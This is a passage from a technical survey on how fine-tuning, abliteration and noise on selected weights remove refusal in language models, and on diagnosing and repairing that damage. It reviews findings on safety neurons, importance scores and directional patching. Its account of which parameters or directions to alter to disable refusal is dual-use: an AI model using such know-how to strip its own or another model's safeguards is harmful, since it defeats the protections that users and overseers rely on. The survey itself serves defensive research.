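| All matrices, five passes | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 |
| Attention matrices only, three passes | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 |
| Attack that spreads the update | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

In the two ordinary attacks, the part of the update along the main alignment directions did less damage than the whole update scaled down to the same size. If fine-tuning worked mainly by counteracting those directions, that part should have done the most damage. This is evidence against the mechanism Perin and colleagues propose, but it is not conclusive, because a commercial chat model's alignment update contains all of its chat training and the fine-tuning data here were harmful. Wang and colleagues' near-zero safety projections also suggest that fine-tuning moves a model away from safe behaviour without simply reversing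 its safety training.

Overlap with the refusal direction supports the same conclusion. Han and Takahashi found that the refusal direction accounted for about 2% of the update's norm in their small checkpoints, roughly what a random direction would. In the harmful fine-tunes of Lee and colleagues, it accounted for 2.1 to 2.5 times as much as a random vector, which is still far less than 1% of the squared norm. Nearly all of the weight change lies outside that direction, including whatever part of it stops refusal.

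The evidence therefore supports the claim that alignment training can instill refusal by changing each weight matrix along a few directions, and that later training can remove it by changing the matrix along others. This is weaker than the claim that safety occupies a separate subspace.

### Why the weights alone cannot settle it

A change in weights has an effect only through the inputs that reach it. If a matrix receives the vector x, the change in its output is ΔW x. For example, let

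ΔW = [[0, 3], [0, 0]].

The input (1, 0) produces no change, while (0, 1) produces a change of 3. If harmful requests always arrive as the first input and harmless ones as the second, this update does not affect refusal, however large its norm is. If the two are swapped, it could remove refusal completely. The norm, the singular values and the participation ratio are the same in both cases.

Even ΔW x is only the change in one matrix's output, and later layers may amplify it, cancel it or be unaffected by it. Engineers have to run prompts through the model to learn whether a change affects refusal. They can undo the change in one block of layers and test the hybrid model, or compute an importance score for each weight based on its effect on the output. The weight difference is still worth computing first, because it confirms which checkpoint the fine-tune started from and rules out every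 layer that did not change.

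## Locating the parameters on which refusal depends

A weight's contribution to the loss of refusal depends on both how much fine-tuning changed it and how strongly it affects refusal. Suppose a model's refusal margin, in logits, is 4a + 0.1b, and fine-tuning lowers a by 1 and b by 10. The change in a lowers the margin by 4 logits and the change in b by only 1, although b moved ten times as far. If a third weight also supports refusal but has not changed, deleting it would make the model refuse less, but that weight did not cause the damage.

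Several methods estimate how much refusal depends on a given weight, but they give different locations for the important weights. Most examine only an aligned checkpoint, so they estimate which weights refusal needs rather than what fine-tuning broke.

### Importance scores

The oldest scores come from pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights that hardly matter. The pruning method Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of its input:

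I_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖.

Here W_ij is the weight connecting input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a dataset. In 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues applied pruning scores to safety in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored weights on safety data and on ordinary data, and looked for those that mattered for safety data but not for ordinary data. The next table shows this comparison for three invented weights.

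| Weight | Size | Input strength, refusals | Input strength, ordinary answers | Importance, refusals | Importance, ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first and third weights have the highest scores on refusals, but the third is also among the top two on ordinary answers. That leaves the first, which is the smallest of the three weights. Subtracting each weight's score on ordinary answers from its score on refusals also selects the first, with differences of 3.5, −10 and 0.

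Wanda needs only forward passes, but it doesn't measure whether the output a weight feeds into affects refusal. Another pruning score, SNIP, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss on a written refusal. This is a linear estimate of the effect of deleting the weight, so it can be wrong when the loss changes nonlinearly, as attribution patching can.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, object that these scores make the wrong assumption about how far each weight will move. (They are a different group from the one that measured safety loss on Alpaca in 2023.) Their Expected Safety Impact (ESI) is

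ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|,

where S is the average probability that a judge model labels the answers to harmful prompts safe. The standard deviation σ stands in for the distance that training would typically move the weight. A single weight in one checkpoint has only one value, so σ has to describe a group of weights, presumably the whole matrix. In that case, the gradient alone ranks the weights within a matrix, and σ matters only for comparisons between matrices. Engineers who have both checkpoints don't need a stand-in, because they can multiply the gradient by the actual weight change.

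Like a refusal rate, S has no ordinary gradient. Qi and colleagues replace each token with a weighted mixture of tokens, which lets the gradient pass from the judge back into the model. For the earlier example of 40 prompts, with an 8-billion-weight judge, this takes roughly 9 × 10¹⁴ operations, fewer than the behavioural test. Storing a score for every weight is harder, so they estimate a cut-off from a 1% sample, then go through the model one layer at a time and keep only the weights that score above it.

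To test the scores, they added random noise to the 1% of weights that each method ranked highest and measured attack success on HarmBench.

| Weights that received noise | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 3.2% |
| Random 1% | 15.6% | 3.5% |
| Top 1% by Wanda | 36.8% | 7.5% |
| Top 1% by SNIP | 37.6% | 9.8% |
| Top 1% by ESI | 59.1% | 24.2% |

An answer counted as a successful attack only if it fully carried out the request, so the noise had not simply turned the output into gibberish. ESI evidently finds weights that safety is sensitive to, but the test doesn't confirm the linear formula behind it. Gaussian noise centred on zero is as likely to raise a weight as to lower it, so its linear effect on safety averages to zero. Yet attack success rose in all eight models, including an unaligned Qwen model that started at 55.1% and could just as well have become safer.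 A more likely explanation is curvature in how safety responds to weight changes, which ESI leaves out.

### Safety neurons and safety layers

Other methods score units larger than single weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, define a neuron as one row or column of any weight matrix. They call a neuron a safety neuron if switching it off changes the layer's output by more than a threshold on every harmful query in a set. For an MLP neuron, this change is its activation multiplied by the length of its output vector, so the score is closely related to Wanda's.

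The score measures only the change within one layer, which may not affect the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore set the detected neurons, about 0.5% of the total, to zero. Average attack success rose from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama-3-8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it to only 6.0% and 21.9%. Accuracy on MMLU and on school mathematics fell by 0.4 to 3.5 points. However, they scored attacks by keywords, which can overstate compliance.

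In Llama-2, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention. When the researchers switched off the safety neurons layer by layer from the bottom up, refusal had almost disappeared after 10 layers in Llama-2 and Mistral and after 16 in Llama-3. When they started from the top, they had to switch off nearly all the safety neurons to get the same result.

These neurons are less specific to safety than their name suggests. The detection uses only harmful queries, so it can also select neurons that the model needs for any text. Zhao and colleagues ran the same detection on Wikipedia articles and found considerable overlap between the two sets of neurons. They later tried to protect safety by training only the safety neurons outside the overlap. This worked only partially, which they attributed to having too few such neurons.

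Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compare two checkpoints instead. One has ordinary instruction training, and the other has had safety training as well. Both read the same prompts and the answers that the first checkpoint wrote. For each MLP neuron, the *change score* is the root mean square difference between its two activations:

change score = √( (1/n) Σ (a₁ − a₂)² ),

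where the sum covers all n answer tokens. If a neuron's activations are 1 and 2 in the first checkpoint and 4 and 6 in the second, its score is √((9 + 16)/2), or 3.5. Chen and colleagues used 200 prompts, which gave about 40,000 activations per neuron. At that size, scoring the example model would take about as much arithmetic as the behavioural test.

In each of their three models, they selected the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons, which make up between 2.9% and 5.7% of the model's MLP neurons. These were mostly in the deep layers of Llama-2 and Mistral, and in the first and last layers of Gemma.

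In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) used hidden states to locate whole layers on which refusal depends, and found a band of them in the middle of the network. They also froze this band during later fine-tuning to test whether the model stayed safe.

### How the definitions produce different answers

| Method | Unit | A unit counts if | Share selected | Main location |
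|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Layer | Hidden states mark the layer as important for safety | A band of layers | Middle layers |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neuron | Its activation changed during safety training | 2.9–5.7% of MLP neurons | Deep layers in two models, first and last in one |
| Zhao and colleagues | Row or column | Removing it alters the layer's output on every harmful query | Under 1% of parameters | Early layers, mostly attention |
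| Qi and colleagues | Single weight | The judge's safety score is sensitive to it | Fixed in advance, 0.1–5% | Value matrices and MLPs in the middle layers |

The shares are a poor measure of how much of a model is responsible for safety, because each depends on a cut-off. Chen and colleagues chose theirs by how many neurons they had to patch, while Zhao and colleagues set a threshold on the change in a layer's output. In Llama-3-8B, adding noise to the top 0.1% of weights ranked by ESI raised attack success to 42.4%, and adding it to the top 5% raised it to 62.0%. The effect grows gradually, so there is no obvious cut-off for safety-critical weights. The denominators also differ. In Llama-2-7B, 5.7% of the MLP neurons corresponds to about 3.7% of all the weights.

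Removing refusal can also take fewer parts than restoring it, as in the three-component circuit described earlier. Zhao and colleagues removed neurons, while Chen and colleagues patched them in, so findings of 0.5% and 5% could both be true of the same model.

The disagreement over attention has a simpler cause. Chen and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, and their training method, (IA)³, learned one scaling factor per neuron and left the attention weights unchanged. Their experiment therefore could not have located safety in attention. Zhao and colleagues searched both MLPs and attention, so their result is more informative on this point.

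The depth results are harder to reconcile. Switching off early neurons also spoils the input to every later layer, so it can stop refusal even if the decision happens much later. A high change score can instead overstate the role of a deep neuron, which may change only because its input does. The earlier patching results fit the idea that the lower half of the network builds a representation of the request and later layers turn it into an answer. If so, several of these locations could be correct, each for a different step. Architecture also matters, since in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token, the highest ESI scores were in late MLPs rather than in the middle.

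The choice of intervention affects which method seems to work best, because each method did well under the kind of change it assumes. On Llama-3-8B, adding noise to the safety neurons identified by Zhao and colleagues raised attack success to 28.5%, less than half the figure for ESI. But Zhao and colleagues selected their neurons by the effect of removing them, and removal raised attack success above 80% on their own measure.

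### Checking a location by patching

Patching can test whether the selected parts produce the safety behaviour. Chen and colleagues copied the activations of their 20,000 neurons from the safety-trained checkpoint into the one with only instruction training. They did this at every step while the model wrote its answer, as in lockstep patching. They report that this recovered more than 90% of the safety performance.

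The exact figure depends on how recovery is calculated. Lower scores mean safer answers. For Gemma on the BeaverTails prompts, the score was −8.2 without the patch, −12.6 with it and −13.6 in the safety-trained checkpoint. The patched score is 93% of the safety-trained one, but the unpatched score was already 60% of it. The effect formula introduced for patching divides the change the patch produced (4.4) by the gap between the unpatched and safety-trained scores (5.4), which gives a recovery of 0.81. The table applies this formula to all the published scores.

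| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The neurons therefore transferred between two thirds and all of the difference, which is still strong evidence that they account for much of it. Copying the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. This control is weaker than it looks, because most neurons hardly changed during safety training, so copying them alters little. A better comparison would use neurons that changed just as much for some other reason. Chen and colleagues partly made this comparison by selecting neurons on other kinds of prompts, and found that those selected on safety prompts improved safety the most.

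Even so, some of the selected neurons also affect helpfulness. When the researchers trained another version of each model for helpfulness, about 15,000 neurons appeared in both the safety and helpfulness selections. Copying the helpful version's activations for these neurons into the safe version made it more helpful and less safe in all three models. A repair that resets these neurons to their activations in the aligned model could therefore also change ordinary answers.

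Engineers would compute each neuron's change score between the aligned and damaged checkpoints, then patch the highest-scoring neurons together. Testing one set with lockstep generation takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations in the earlier example, far fewer than patching the neurons one at a time. The method relies on each neuron having the same function in both checkpoints. (IA)³ ensures this by changing only each neuron's scale, but full fine-tuning may change its function. As with any activation patch, restoring refusal would not show that the weights around those neurons caused the damage.

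### Training only the located parameters

Another way to test a location is to train only the parameters there. In SN-Tune, Zhao and colleagues train only the safety neurons, for one pass over 50 refusals. This reduced the average success rate of direct harmful requests and three jailbreak methods from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral, without reducing general ability. However, brief training on refusals often works whichever parameters are trained, so these figures alone are weak evidence that refusal depends on those neurons.

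Qi and colleagues compared several choices of which parameters to train on the same refusal data. They used the Llama-3-8B base model, which has had no safety training, and measured attack success on HarmBench. Attack success fell from 41.2% to 32.7% when they trained a random 1% of the weights, to 17.0% with the weights SN-Tune chose, and to 5.2% with those ESI chose. The choice of weights clearly mattered when so few were trained. But LoRA, which needs no search for safety weights, lowered attack success to 18.4%, and training every weight lowered it to 4.0%. The main advantage of choosing the weights well was therefore changing less of the model, which also preserved general ability better than full training did.

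Zhao and colleagues also tested whether safety lasts longer with RSN-Tune, a variant that doesn't train the safety neurons that also matter on Wikipedia text. After later training on school mathematics, attack success on Llama-2 was 41% with no prior safety tuning, 38% with SN-Tune and 26% with RSN-Tune. For Mistral, the figures were 79%, 72% and 41%.

### Fisher sharpness in the last layers

Guo and colleagues locate sensitive parameters by curvature. They divide the model into blocks, each of which is one weight matrix in one layer. For refusal i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of that refusal with respect to the weights in a block. The empirical Fisher matrix is

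F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

and its largest eigenvalue is the block's *sharpness*. It measures how strongly the refusals respond to a small weight change in the most sensitive direction. If two refusals have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5, so the sharpness is 4.5.

They measured sharpness on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals, before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Sharpness increased 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the MLP's output into the residual stream, but fell in the middle layers. As a control, they measured sharpness for correct answers in a model trained on SciQ, a set of science questions. The same fine-tuning increased it only 1.2-fold in the last layer. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the late pathway from harmful requests to refusals fragile.

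At 100 tokens per example, computing the gradients for one task and one checkpoint of the example model takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Comparing two checkpoints on both tasks takes 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations, slightly more than the behavioural test. There is no need to build the full Fisher matrix for a down-projection, which would have 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries, because the 100 × 100 table of dot products between the gradients, divided by 100, has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Storing the 100 gradients for one down-projection takes about 12 gigabytes, so it makes sense to process one block at a time.

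Lost refusal may cause the rise in sharpness rather than result from it. Suppose a refusal consists of one token with probability p. The gradient of log p is then proportional to 1 − p, and its square to (1 − p)². If fine-tuning lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, the squared gradient grows 2,500-fold even if nothing else changes. SciQ accuracy fell much less than refusal did, from 90.9% to 77.4%, so sharpness should rise less on SciQ. This doesn't explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers, because a larger error at the output would by itself raise sharpness in every layer. The fall suggests that fine-tuning also changed how strongly those layers influence the refusal.

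Sharpness also leaves out how far the weights moved. For a small weight change Δθ, the expansion that Guo and colleagues give for the departure from aligned behaviour is

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

with F measured at the aligned checkpoint. A block with a sharpness of 100 that moved by 0.01 in its most sensitive direction contributes 0.005. One with a sharpness of 1 that moved by 1 contributes 0.5, a hundred times as much. Engineers can compute this quantity for each block from the same gradients, as the average of (gᵢ·Δθ)² divided by 2. It combines importance with actual change, although it may fail after a long fine-tune, when Δθ is no longer small.

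Guo and colleagues' last-layer patch can't confirm the Fisher result, because a full-state patch at the last layer succeeds no matter where the damage is. A more specific check would be to copy only the aligned model's down-projection weights into the damaged checkpoint and test whether refusal returns.

### Why single weights may be the wrong unit

Two models can compute exactly the same function with different weights, and importance scores can differ between them. In an attention head, the value matrix W_V produces vectors that the output matrix W_O then writes into the residual stream. If R is any rotation, replacing W_V with RW_V and W_O with W_O Rᵀ changes nothing, because

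W_O RᵀRW_V = W_O W_V.

Suppose the gradient of a safety score is 5 for one weight in a value matrix and 0 for another in the same column. A suitable rotation changes these gradients to 3 and 4 without changing the model's answers, but safety now seems to depend on two weights instead of one. The sum of the absolute gradients rises from 5 to 7, while the sum of their squares stays at 25.

This matters for ESI because Qi and colleagues found many of the critical weights in value matrices, and they compare layers by adding up absolute scores. Their noise test still shows that the selected weights matter in the checkpoint they tested. But the finding that safety depends on 1% of the weights partly reflects the axes in which training happened to store those weights. The axes aren't completely arbitrary, since common optimisers adjust the step for each weight separately, but the model's function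 doesn't determine them.

MLP neurons are a better-defined unit. Each one passes through its own nonlinear function, so a rotation that mixed them would generally change the model's output. They can still be rescaled, though. In Llama's MLPs, multiplying a neuron's up-projection weights by 10 and dividing its down-projection weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Wanda's scores for the up-projection weights become ten times as high, while SNIP's stay the same. The gradients for the neuron's down-projection weights also become ten times as large, so Fisher sharpness can change without any change in behaviour. This is a problem when comparing different matrices, but much less of a problem when comparing the same matrix before and after a short fine-tune, because its scale barely changes.

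Whole attention heads, MLP neurons and matrices are therefore safer units for diagnosis than individual weights. Engineers can also patch or swap them as a group to test their combined effect directly.

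## Telling apart kinds of damage that produce the same behaviour

Different kinds of internal damage can make a model comply with the same harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal margin,

k·a − c,

is positive. Here a is the size of the refusal component in the hidden state at some layer, k is how strongly the later layers respond to that component, and c is their pull toward compliance. The table shows three invented ways of lowering the margin from 8 to −2.

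| Checkpoint | a | k | c | Margin | Margin with a restored to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | – |
| Component lost | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| Response weakened | 6 | 1/3 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Pull toward compliance strengthened | 6 | 2 | 14 | −2 | −2 |

A test on harmful requests can't distinguish the three damaged checkpoints, but restoring the refusal component repairs only one of them. An internal test is most likely to change the diagnosis when checkpoints behave the same way but need different repairs.

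### Three routes to a high harmfulness score

In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed refusal from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways. In harmful supervised tuning, the model learned to imitate harmful answers. In harmful reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers, and a judge model rewarded the more harmful ones. The third method, abliteration, edits the weights without training so that they no longer write along the refusal direction.

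GPT-4o mini rated the models' answers for harm from 1 to 5. All six damaged checkpoints averaged about 4.6 to 5.0 on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, while the aligned Qwen model averaged 1.0 and 1.6. Kabir and Tiganj still conclude that the damage differs. They classify abliteration as deleting one localised feature, reinforcement learning as leaving the representation of safety largely intact but changing how the model acts on it, and supervised tuning as causing drift throughout the model.

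The checkpoints were less evenly matched than these scores suggest. On a combined set of prompts from HarmBench and BabyBLUE, a benchmark that also checks whether harmful answers are valid, Llama complied with 46% of requests after supervised tuning, 78% after abliteration and 81% after reinforcement learning. Qwen's rates were closer, at 67%, 69% and 74%. Some of the internal differences in Llama may therefore reflect different amounts of safety loss rather than different kinds.

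### Similarity and the models' own judgements

Kabir and Tiganj used CKA and representational similarity analysis to compare the hidden states of each damaged checkpoint with those of its aligned original. Like CKA, representational similarity analysis compares how two models arrange the same prompts, but it uses the distances between the prompts' hidden states. By both measures, reinforcement learning left the states closest to the original in both model families.

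The size of the updates could explain this result. Supervised tuning used a learning rate a hundred times that of reinforcement learning, and with the optimiser used in both runs, the distance the weights move at each step is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that these settings may partly account for the greater drift. They also report that stopping supervised tuning early left compliance noticeably lower, so they couldn't easily match both compliance and drift. Comparing the norms of the weight differences would show how unequal the updates were. Scaling the supervised update down to the same norm would make the comparison fairer, provided the model still complied.

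Refusal may not depend on a representation, even a well-preserved one. In models that process images as well as text, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) found directions that detected harm with an AUROC of up to 0.99, but removing them did not change the models' responses.

Kabir and Tiganj also had each checkpoint judge harmful requests instead of answering them. They asked whether a request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. They read the judgements from the probabilities of the answer labels, so the model didn't have to write any text. After reinforcement learning, both models judged the requests almost as they had before the damage. Supervised tuning severely weakened the judgements in both. Abliteration weakened them somewhat in Qwen but hardly at all in Llama.

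This *self-audit* takes little compute and separates the two training routes, but a model can fail it for more than one reason. After supervised tuning, Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 68.9% to 24.9%. A model that can no longer follow instructions may fail the audit even if its hidden states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The frozen probes of Lee and colleagues still ranked most harmful and harmless prompts correctly after harmful supervised training. The audit also used only harmful requests, so a checkpoint that called every request a serious violation would pass. Adding harmless prompts would expose such a checkpoint.

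Asking a model about its own safety is much less useful. The damaged Qwen checkpoints generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests but complied with most of them.

### The safety-reflection prompt

If a model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it, a reminder might be enough to restore refusal. Kabir and Tiganj tested this with a prompt that told the model to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, then give only its final answer. After reinforcement learning, the prompt lowered the harmfulness score on AdvBench from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 in Llama. They take this as evidence that safety-related representations remain available after reinforcement learning but no longer reliably guide behaviour.

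The supervised tuning results fit this contrast poorly. Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, a drop of 2.4 points, compared with 2.3 after reinforcement learning. This drop was as large as the one Kabir and Tiganj treat as evidence of preserved safety, yet they call the effect on supervised models negligible. The prompt therefore did not separate the two kinds of damage in Llama, and any real contrast is limited to Qwen.

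The harmfulness score also doesn't show how the prompt worked, because a confused or irrelevant answer can score as low as a refusal. Llama's supervised checkpoint was prone to poor answers, and only 67% of its compliant answers in the combined benchmark were valid, compared with 82% after reinforcement learning. Counting refusals separately would help, as would a control prompt of the same length that asked the model to think about something unrelated to safety. With those additions, the reflection prompt would be a useful test for teams that can't access the model's internals.

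### Patching only the refusal direction

Directional patching restores only the component of the hidden state along the aligned checkpoint's refusal direction. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h_A and h_D are the aligned and damaged states as before, the patched state is

h = h_D + λ (v·h_A − v·h_D) v.

Setting λ = 1 gives the single-component patch described for probes, with v in place of the probe's direction. A λ above 1 pushes the component past its aligned value.

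Kabir and Tiganj tried the patch at several layers and strengths on a held-out set of harmful prompts. The best patch strongly restored refusal after abliteration, restored some of it after reinforcement learning and had almost no effect after supervised tuning. The order was the same in both model families. They also measured how much of the original gap between harmful and harmless prompts remained along v. Reinforcement learning preserved much more of it than supervised tuning did, and abliteration removed nearly all of it.

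Patching is almost certain to restore refusal after abliteration, because abliteration stops the weights from writing along the refusal direction and the patch puts that component back. This result is a positive control, confirming that the procedure can restore refusal when the missing component is the cause, but it adds little to what is already known about abliteration from the edit itself.

After reinforcement learning, most of the component was still present, so a patch with λ = 1 could change little. A higher λ can restore refusal even if a missing component wasn't the main problem. For example, if a is 5 instead of 6 in the invented checkpoint with the stronger pull toward compliance, the margin is 2 × 5 − 14 = −4. Restoring a to 6 raises the margin only to −2, but λ = 3 raises a to 8 and the margin to 2, so the model refuses even though the stronger pull toward compliance is still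 there. Engineers should therefore report the result at λ = 1 separately from the best result in the sweep.

A random direction is the natural control. It should use the same step length and go through the same search over layers and strengths, because the best of many attempts can look good by chance. Kabir and Tiganj describe matched random-direction controls, but the text gives no results for them. Without those results, the partial recovery after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the refusal direction in particular was responsible.

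Restoring this one component wasn't enough after supervised tuning, but the damage still may not be spread throughout the model. In Lee and colleagues' Llama checkpoints, which were also trained on harmful answers, the later layers could still produce a refusal once they received the whole aligned state. That result may not carry over, because Lee and colleagues trained only attention adapters, while Kabir and Tiganj trained every weight.

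The three-way classification reasonably describes the six checkpoints, but it can't yet be generalised to the three training methods, because each method was run only once per model and we don't know how much results vary between runs. Kabir and Tiganj also caution that directional patching and similarity scores alone cannot establish whether safety representations have survived or whether a repair would work in practice.

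### Stages of refusal

An earlier comparison suggests that the training method alone doesn't determine the kind of damage. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divided refusal into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, opening the answer with a refusal, and completing the answer without harmful content. It compared two supervised fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one that taught the model harmful answers and one that taught it to introduce itself with a new identity. Both raised the average harmfulness score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5.

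| Stage | Test | After training on harmful answers | After training on a new identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Frozen probe at every layer | Harm signal drops sharply after layer 19 | Close to the aligned model |
| Opening | Average change in the logits of suppressed opening tokens, mostly refusals | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Completion | Force the answer to begin with a refusal | Harmful content often follows | Harmful content follows more often |

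The completion test shows that a model can begin with a refusal and still go on to answer unsafely. When Leong and colleagues supplied the first 50 tokens of a refusal, the rate of unsafe answers was still about half of what it was without them. A first-token margin, such as the one Guo and colleagues used, would miss this damage. The test needs no hidden states, only an interface that lets engineers write the beginning of the model's answer.

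Leong and colleagues used activation patching only on the aligned model. They copied states from harmful requests into runs on harmless versions of the same requests, such as one about making a pie instead of a bomb. Information about harm moved from the harmful words to the chat template's first token at around layer 10, and to the end of the prompt at around layer 14. The patching showed where to expect a signal, but the probe, the logits and the forced openings distinguished the two damaged models.

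The evidence on recognition is the least certain, because a frozen probe can't show whether the information was gone after layer 19 or only encoded differently. Still, the two fine-tunes differed clearly at that stage, although both were supervised and produced equally harmful models, so "supervised tuning" is too broad a label for one kind of damage.

Neither group's comparison covers fine-tuning on harmless data, which is the case many companies face. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) separates this from harmful fine-tuning because it removes some refusals without explicitly teaching harmful answers. If the two kinds of fine-tuning also change a model's internals differently, a model fine-tuned on harmless data may have none of the kinds of damage described here.

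### How the original training shapes the refusal circuit

Which parts can break may also depend on how the model learned to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B by three methods: ordinary supervised training, supervised training with written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The refusal directions already differed between training methods. In all three models, the directions from ordinary supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. Whole-layer patching distinguished the methods less well, because its effects peaked in the late layers under every method.

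Patching single components showed what had changed within those layers. In Llama, the late attention head that worked against refusal after ordinary supervised training (−0.33) had a weaker effect after training with reasoning (−0.20) and after ORPO (−0.15). After training with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had an effect of +0.90, while ORPO spread the effects over several MLPs. A cosine between refusal directions could not have identified these components.

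The pattern did not hold in the other models. In Gemma, ordinary supervised training and ORPO gave all the tested components similar positive effects, between 0.24 and 0.47. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under every method. So an engineer can't take a list of important heads from one model and apply it to another, even if both learned to refuse by the same method.

The models containing these circuits also behave differently. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes several kinds of jailbreak, attack success for Llama was 34.3% after ordinary supervised training, 6.7% with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. ORPO also used a smaller set of prompts, so the training objective may not explain every difference. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* did not fine-tune the models again to see which circuits broke most easily. Its results are therefore a reason to map the aligned checkpoint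 before interpreting a component sweep of the damaged one, but they can't be used to predict where the damage will be.

### Which distinctions needed patching

Ordinary tests of ability and accuracy can separate harmful tuning from abliteration. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared the two in six models. Performance on general tasks fell by an average of 13.4% after harmful tuning and 2.2% after abliteration, though one model performed worse after abliteration than after harmful tuning. Hallucination was a more consistent sign. Every model hallucinated more after harmful tuning than after abliteration, both when answering questions and when summarising.

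The weight difference is better still for identifying abliteration. If r̂ is the direction that the edit removes from a matrix W, the change is

ΔW = −r̂ r̂ᵀW.

Every column of ΔW is a multiple of r̂, so ΔW has rank 1 and a participation ratio of 1. If the edit uses one direction throughout the model, the changes to all the edited matrices share that output direction. Ordinary training is very unlikely to leave this pattern. Engineers can find it without running any prompts, and rounding in the saved weights should distort it only slightly.

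Behavioural signs of damage can disappear while the safety loss remains. Kabir and Tiganj asked their models about things that don't exist and counted how often the models answered as if those things were real. Both training routes raised this rate to 97–99%, from 16% in the aligned Llama model and 61% in the aligned Qwen model. A little more training aimed at this fault cut the rate to 2% in Llama's reinforcement-learning checkpoint, but the checkpoint's compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%. An engineer who relied on such answers to recognise this kind of damage would have missed it.

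| Distinction | Test that made it | What patching added |
|---|---|---|
| Abliteration or training | Weight difference, hallucination | Confirmation that the missing component matters |
| Harmful supervised tuning or reinforcement learning | Self-audit, general ability | A different response to directional patching |
| Harmful answers or a new identity | Frozen probe, logits | Nothing, because the patches covered only the aligned model |
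| Original training method | Cosine between refusal directions | The heads and MLPs involved |

Most of these distinctions concern how someone trained or edited the model. A team that ran the fine-tune already knows this, so confirming it doesn't help them repair the model. Working out how the model was changed matters mainly for a downloaded checkpoint with an unknown history.

What such a team doesn't know is whether its model's later layers can still produce a refusal, and patching can test that directly. A directional patch with λ = 1 and a full-state patch at the same layer give different information:

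| Directional patch | Full-state patch | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Restores refusal | Restores refusal | The missing refusal component explains much of the loss |
| No effect | Restores refusal | The damaged state lacks something else that refusal needs |
| No effect | No effect | Changes in later layers are enough to prevent refusal |

The directional patch and the full-state patch should both be lockstep patches, so that unpatched positions can't cause a failure. If the damaged checkpoint has kept its refusal component, the directional patch changes almost nothing, and only the full-state result is informative.

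The directional patch saves little compute once engineers tune it. In the earlier example, one lockstep patch takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, whether it changes one component or the whole state. Trying eight layers at five strengths takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than a full-state sweep of all 32 layers, and the random-direction control doubles that. It therefore makes sense to run the full-state sweep first, then patch the refusal direction only at layers where patching the whole state restores refusal.

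## Restoring layers, heads and neurons compared with restoring the refusal direction

After diagnosing a damaged checkpoint, engineers can try to repair it by restoring parts of the aligned model, such as layers, attention heads or neurons, which patching can help them choose. Alternatively, they can restore only the aligned model's refusal direction. This needs just a direction, a layer and a strength, so if it worked as well, much of the search for damaged parts would be unnecessary.

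### How the two repairs work

To restore parts, engineers proceed as follows:

1. Rank the parts by a test, such as the effect of patching each one or its similarity to the same part of the aligned checkpoint.
2. Copy the top-ranked parts from the aligned checkpoint, either as hidden states while both models run or, once and for all, as weights.
3. Measure refusal, over-refusal and performance on the task for which the team fine-tuned the model.
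4. Add or remove parts and measure again.

Copying a component's activations can have a very different effect from copying its weights, because its output depends on its input as well as its weights. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the MLP in layer 3. An attention head in layer 10 still has the aligned model's weights, but its output differs because its input does. Copying the head's output from the aligned model may restore refusal, while copying its weights changes nothing.

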